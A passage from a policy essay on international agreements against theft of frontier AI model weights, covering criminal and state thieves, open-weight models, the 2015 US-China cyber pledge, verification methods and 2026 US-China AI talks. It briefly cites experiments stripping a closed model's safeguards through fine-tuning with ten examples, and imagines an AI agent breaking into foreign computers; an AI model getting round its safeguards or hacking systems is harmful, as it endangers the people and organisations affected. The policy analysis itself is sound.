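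The best argument against this pessimistic estimate is that basic security, especially SL3's controls on employees, also makes theft harder for states. Suppose SL3 also reduced the risk from states by a quarter, from 20 percent to 15 percent. The total risk of theft would fall from 24 percent to about 17 percent, and the chance that non-state actors got the weights would fall from 9.75 percent to about 6.2 percent. Most of the reduction in total risk would come from the lower risk of theft by states, which is not part of the agreement.

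The benefit would probably be smallest for the leading developer and larger for companies whose models interest foreign agencies but are not those agencies' top priority. An agreement that does not mention states could still help protect weights from them.

### Criminals who work for governments

The calculation puts each thief in one of two groups, but some hackers belong in both. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) and two criminal hackers over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. According to the prosecutors, the officers protected, directed and paid the hackers. The officers belonged to the FSB unit that dealt with the FBI on cybercrime, so an American request to prosecute the hackers might have gone to the unit that was employing them.

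In other cases the government is a customer. In March 2025 American prosecutors alleged that the Chinese company i-Soon had broken into some computers at the request of China's security ministries, and into others on its own initiative before trying to sell the ministries what it found there. A company that stole weights on its own initiative would probably count as a non-state actor. The narrow agreement would oblige China to punish the theft, but it would not stop a ministry from buying the weights.

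Governments could add a ban on buying stolen weights. They would accept this more easily than a ban on spying, because it would not restrict their own intelligence officers. But it would be hard to enforce, since a ministry could hire the hackers who stole the weights and claim they had been state employees all along.

The duty to extradite or prosecute would still help when a hacker lived in or travelled to another country. Canadian police arrested one of the Yahoo hackers, who lived in Canada, and an American court later sentenced him to five years in prison. Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022 and said the United States had asked it to. Cooperation ended soon afterwards, when Russia invaded Ukraine. A government seems most willing to arrest hackers when it has tolerable relations with the country asking and no use for the hackers.

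The required security level would work better against hired gangs than the criminal clauses would, because a company can stop a skilled gang without knowing who hired it. A gang with a government's tools might still get through.

### Models that anyone can download

An agreement on theft would achieve little if criminals could download an equally capable model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Most were far less capable than frontier models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that R1, the open-weight model it released in January 2025, rivalled leading closed ones. AI Frontiers argues that if open models are good enough for most illicit and core military uses, governments will have no small group of companies to control.

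This objection is strong for abilities that open models already have and weaker for new ones. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. A criminal who stole Mythos before any open model had similar hacking abilities would have gained something he could not download. If an open model caught up nine months later, good security would have kept those abilities from him until then, giving software companies time to fix flaws that Mythos could find.

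Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose a red line against the open release of dangerous models. An agreement on theft would not cover such releases, because a company that publishes its own weights is not stealing them. Governments that wanted this limit would have to negotiate it separately, against opposition from companies and countries that depend on open models.

Gomes, one of the opponents, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and providers that nobody monitors. He prefers safeguards in the hardware that runs the models. His warning applies less to an agreement on theft, which would leave lawful publication alone. But he also cites experiments in which researchers weakened a closed model's restrictions through the developer's customisation service, using as few as ten training examples and spending less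 than 20 cents. If a paying customer can do that, a criminal may not need to steal the weights, though the developer could still notice him and close his account.

The parties would therefore need a way to remove models from the agreement as well as add them. They could remove a model once anyone could download another with similar dangerous abilities. Companies would then pay for SL3 only while theft would give criminals new abilities, which might be a matter of months for many models.

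## Agreements that would cover theft by states

Governments' main options for dealing with theft by states are to promise not to take one another's weights, to let rivals check that the weights stay where they belong, or to pool their defences with allies. China and the United States once made a similar promise about commercial secrets, and its results are still disputed.

### The 2015 promise on commercial spying

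American officials had complained for years that hackers in China's army stole designs, prices and negotiating plans from American companies and passed them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with such thefts. By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and Xi Jinping sent a senior security official to Washington shortly before his state visit. On 25 September the two presidents announced an understanding.

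In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime cases, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The ban on theft did not cover spying for military or political purposes. It would not have prohibited a theft like the one shortly before the agreement, when hackers took records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office.

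The understanding included no inspections or penalties. Each government had to rely on its own intelligence agencies, victims and private security companies to detect violations.

One of those companies, FireEye, published a count in June 2016 of break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China. The break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. FireEye's count is the best public measure of what happened, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise.

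The promise may have deepened the fall that FireEye measured, but it cannot have started it. The charges against the five officers and the threat of sanctions may have persuaded China's leaders that careless hacking was not worth the consequences. Xi was also reorganising the army and fighting corruption, which gave him his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private clients. Some of the work also passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. If that shift accounts for much of the fall, FireEye measured a decline in clumsy break-ins more than in theft.

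There were soon signs that China may have violated the agreement. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that groups it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies from the day after the announcement. CrowdStrike blocked the attempts, so it could not show what the intruders wanted.

The US made firmer accusations in 2018. The US Trade Representative concluded in March that China's commercial hacking had continued, and in November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that run computer systems for other businesses and stealing from clients in at least a dozen countries. China denied the accusations. The American findings came during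 a trade war, but the indictment was detailed and several allied governments publicly supported it.

The promise and the threats behind it probably reduced the cruder kind of theft for a year or more, which is better than many people expected in 2015. But this is a poor guide to how long a similar promise about weights would last, because a frontier model's weights would be much more valuable than most of what those hackers took.

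### A promise not to take weights

The 2015 wording would cover weights that a government stole to help one of its companies, but not weights it stole for its army. Since the same file can serve both, a government could always claim it was for military use. A promise about weights would therefore have to depend on what a government takes rather than why. Each government might promise not to copy, buy or knowingly accept the weights of another country's covered models without permission.

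Even a large drop in attempts might not reduce the risk of theft by much. If foreign agencies make ten serious attempts a year on a company's weights, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a promise reduced the attempts by 90 percent, as in FireEye's count, the chance would fall to 5 percent. But if the one remaining attempt came from a better team with a 30 percent chance of success, the yearly risk would fall only to 30 percent. The shift to more skilled hackers after 2014 suggests that the second case is realistic.

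A breach would also be hard to prove. A developer might recognise a stolen model that was offered to the public, particularly if the developer had trained it to give an odd, secret answer to certain questions. But nobody outside a ministry could put those questions to a model the ministry kept for itself.

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, complicates the evidence further. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA have accused China-based AI companies of distilling American models. A distilled model can pick up some of the original's habits, so a government accused of stealing weights could claim that its companies had only distilled the model. Comparing the two sets of weights would often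 show whether they were stolen, but the accused government would have to hand over its own.

Another problem is that the United States would gain more from the promise than China would, because American companies have most of the best models. China would presumably want something in return, most obviously easier access to American chips. The United States kept its export controls on chips out of the talks in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*) and tightened them two months later.

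The 2015 US-China agreement on commercial cyber theft followed a credible threat of sanctions, and an agreement on model weights would probably need a similar threat. Because a thief cannot be forced to return every copy, the penalty would have to be severe enough to deter the theft.

### Letting a rival check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways for countries such as China and the United States to check on each other's AI work, assuming that a well-resourced state may be trying to cheat. Most of the survey concerns the training and testing of models, but they also suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. The main aim is to let inspectors see how a model is being used, since they can watch every copy if they know where all of them are.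 It would also make the weights harder to steal.

Under such an agreement, each government would promise to keep the weights of its most capable models at a few declared sites and let the other governments check. The checks could take several forms, most of which Scher and Thiergart describe for other purposes.

| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
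| Whether the declared chips are still on the site | Visit, count them and leave cameras | Visitors see the building and some of its security |
| The same, without a visit | Time how long each chip takes to answer servers in different places | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Whether large files can leave quickly | Limit the connections out of each group of chips | Small amounts of data can still get out |
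| Whether the chips did the work the owner declared | Repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust | No such data centre exists yet |
| Which model is running | Use a protected area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved | Current chips may not withstand an attack by a state |

The limit on connections is especially useful against theft. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The limit is meant to stop a government from secretly joining many small data centres into one large training project, but it would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the owner's code. Scher and Thiergart think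 engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology.

Inspectors don't need to see the weights either. A developer can run the weights through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and give the fingerprint to the other side. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. An inspector could later use it to confirm that a machine still held the declared model, but not to find out whether somebody had made another copy.

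### Inspectors and spies

The obvious objection is that inspections would give foreign spies good cover. An inspector would learn where the weights are, how the guards work and which staff have access. A site built to SL5, RAND's highest security level, would also have strict rules against outside devices, including an inspector's instruments. If the owner supplied the instruments instead, the inspector could not be sure they were reliable. American and Russian scientists faced the same problem with warhead components in the Trilateral Initiative.

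Weights are easier to inspect in one respect. The scientists had to measure the secret object itself, but an inspector checking whether weights have left a building can do much of the work at its edge, by examining the outgoing cables, measuring how much data they can carry and watching what people take through the doors. The inspector does not need to know how the machines inside are arranged. These checks would miss an employee who smuggled out a drive without the guards noticing, but they would make the quickest routes for theft visible to both sides.

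Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about verifying agreements because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, but that access is itself a problem for protecting weights. Counting chips and installing cameras could begin immediately, but those methods bring the most foreigners into the building. Most of the more private methods need years of research. One of the quicker ones is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, monitors it and is enclosed so that tampering destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A government could avoid some foreign visits by waiting for better equipment, but it would have no agreement while theft was still fairly easy.

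The checks also have a limit that better equipment would not remove. They show whether a government is guarding its own weights, but they would not detect a stolen copy, which a thief would keep at an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and inspectors could follow them from the factory. Tracking chips could reveal a secret training project, which needs thousands of them. But running a stolen model for a small group of officials takes far fewer, and inspectors could easily miss those.

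So inspections would have to accompany a promise not to steal. Inspections alone would give each government some useful assurance that criminals could not easily get a dangerous model from its rival, but they would not protect either government from theft by the other.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international AI agency that would monitor how countries regulated their developers. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. He points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Withholding chips could therefore hurt a country more than withholding nuclear equipment.

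The threat of withholding chips would be weaker against a country that makes its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the threat is still useful, but less so each year.

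### Sharing protection with allies

Allies could avoid the problem of hostile inspectors by leaving hostile states out of an agreement. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would train frontier models at shared facilities with extensive security. He would start with an agreement on a pilot project, expand it if it went well, bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He expects the partnership to be more secure and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one government or one large company.

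His argument depends partly on cost. In 2024 he cited a forecast that by 2030 the largest training projects could need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Few companies or countries could pay for that alone. If developers found a much cheaper way to train the best models, allies would have less reason to share a facility and outsiders could more easily do without one.

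The members would promise to guard the weights to a common standard and not pass them to anyone else without permission. When Britain and the United States combined their work on the atomic bomb in 1943, each similarly agreed not to give information about it to third parties without the other's consent. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy whom British security officials had cleared, then came to Los Alamos with the British team. Alan Nunn May, another Soviet spy, was also British. Americans such as Theodore Hall spied too, so keeping the British out would not have kept the secret, but each ally brought people whom the others had not vetted.

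Whether a partnership would increase this risk depends on who gets a copy. Suppose that each site holding the weights has a 5 percent chance per year of having them stolen. If five members each keep a copy instead of sharing one site, the yearly chance of at least one theft rises from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Members could avoid most of this increase by keeping the weights in one place and using the model over a secure connection. They would then depend on the host country, which could cut off their access.

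Allies have learned to worry about losing access. In 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it six years later. A country that lost access to a shared model might also build its own, and then there would be another set of weights to protect.

Allies can detect a breach of an agreement more easily than rivals can, because they may already share intelligence and can accept one another's investigators. But allies also spy on each other. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst, passed large numbers of secret documents to Israel in the 1980s. A partnership would need a rule against members taking each other's weights, and would have some of the same difficulty enforcing it as rivals would.

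The partnership would not reduce theft attempts by states outside it, because those states would have promised nothing, and it might increase them. Gathering the richest democracies' chips and scientists in one project would create the best single target in the world for spies. China would also see the project as an attempt to shut it out, whatever the members said about peaceful aims.

### Protecting weights at home

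Each government could instead help its own companies build better defences, which needs no agreement from foreign governments. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked several such measures among their top ten priorities: confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, was fourth, joint investment by governments and companies was sixth, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights was eighth. The paper also recommends that governments share classified warnings with AI companies and help them vet staff.

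That makes it the easiest option to start and the only one that still works if everyone else cheats. An ally with good engineers but little money might do better in a partnership, but the United States already has most of the companies, the chips and the intelligence agencies. Its main reason to share would be to gain support, money or a say over what its allies do, rather than to improve its own security.

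Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an international agreement might not be necessary if the United States kept its lead through chip controls and very strong protection for weights. It could then regulate frontier AI at home, at least for a time. But nobody has yet built protection that strong. A government relying on this plan would have to hope that its companies reached SL5 before a rival made a serious attempt, and that the rival did not catch up on its own.

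### Strong security and suspicion

People disagree about whether better protection makes rivalry safer. One argument that it does is that security gives the leading developer time to be careful. A company twelve months ahead of its rival could spend six months testing a new model and still be ahead if its weights were safe. If the rival had just copied them, the two would be level, and the company would fall behind if it stopped to test. But the leader may use that time to go faster instead.

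The case against is that a closed laboratory looks much the same from outside whether its staff are being careful or preparing to dominate everyone else. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage add that a rival that can neither see nor disrupt a project may turn to something worse. The country's own legislature may also know little about what a small, vetted staff is building behind several layers of isolation. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective ways to check a country's claims, and both depend on employees being able to talk to someone outside.

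In arms control, rivals have sometimes accepted monitoring while keeping their secrets. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit their missiles, and promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other or deliberately hide missiles from them. Neither had to share its missile designs. Governments could similarly ban the theft of AI model weights while accepting that others will observe data centres, count chips and measure power use.

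This would calm some fears but not the most important one, which is about what a rival's model can do. Satellites can show that a data centre is growing, but judging the model inside would take test results that the other side could believe. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected area of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but they warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. Until it improves, strong security will probably make rivals more suspicious. Strong security still seems better than leaving weights exposed, since a rival that stole them would have the model itself.

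### What China and the United States have discussed

Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly since September 2026, but they have mostly concerned accidents. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the AI part of those talks the two countries' first dialogue on the subject and said it took place within their regular trade consultations.

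At the end of Xi's state visit that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both refer to risks and benefits in general, and neither quoted passage mentions theft.

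Specialists who spoke to VOA expected the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also included deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel could in principle carry a warning that a dangerous model had leaked to criminals. It would be much less useful after a theft by the other government, because the victim would be reporting the theft to the government that committed it.

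On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next stage to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list theft of weights as a topic. Comparing tests could still help later, because an agreement on weights would need a shared way of deciding which models were dangerous enough to cover.

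Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

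When the presidents met, a scandal over alleged Chinese espionage had already reached the leadership of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. China had called the accusations groundless, and Bessent told reporters that the presidents did not discuss the matter. Three days before the meeting, the United States had also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Both governments seem to prefer to keep their AI safety talks separate from their disputes over technology, which makes the talks easier to continue but means they do not cover theft.

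The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. Trump has said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Foreign inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that. A spoken promise not to steal weights would be easier, but it would have even less backing than the 2015 promise, which was at least in writing.
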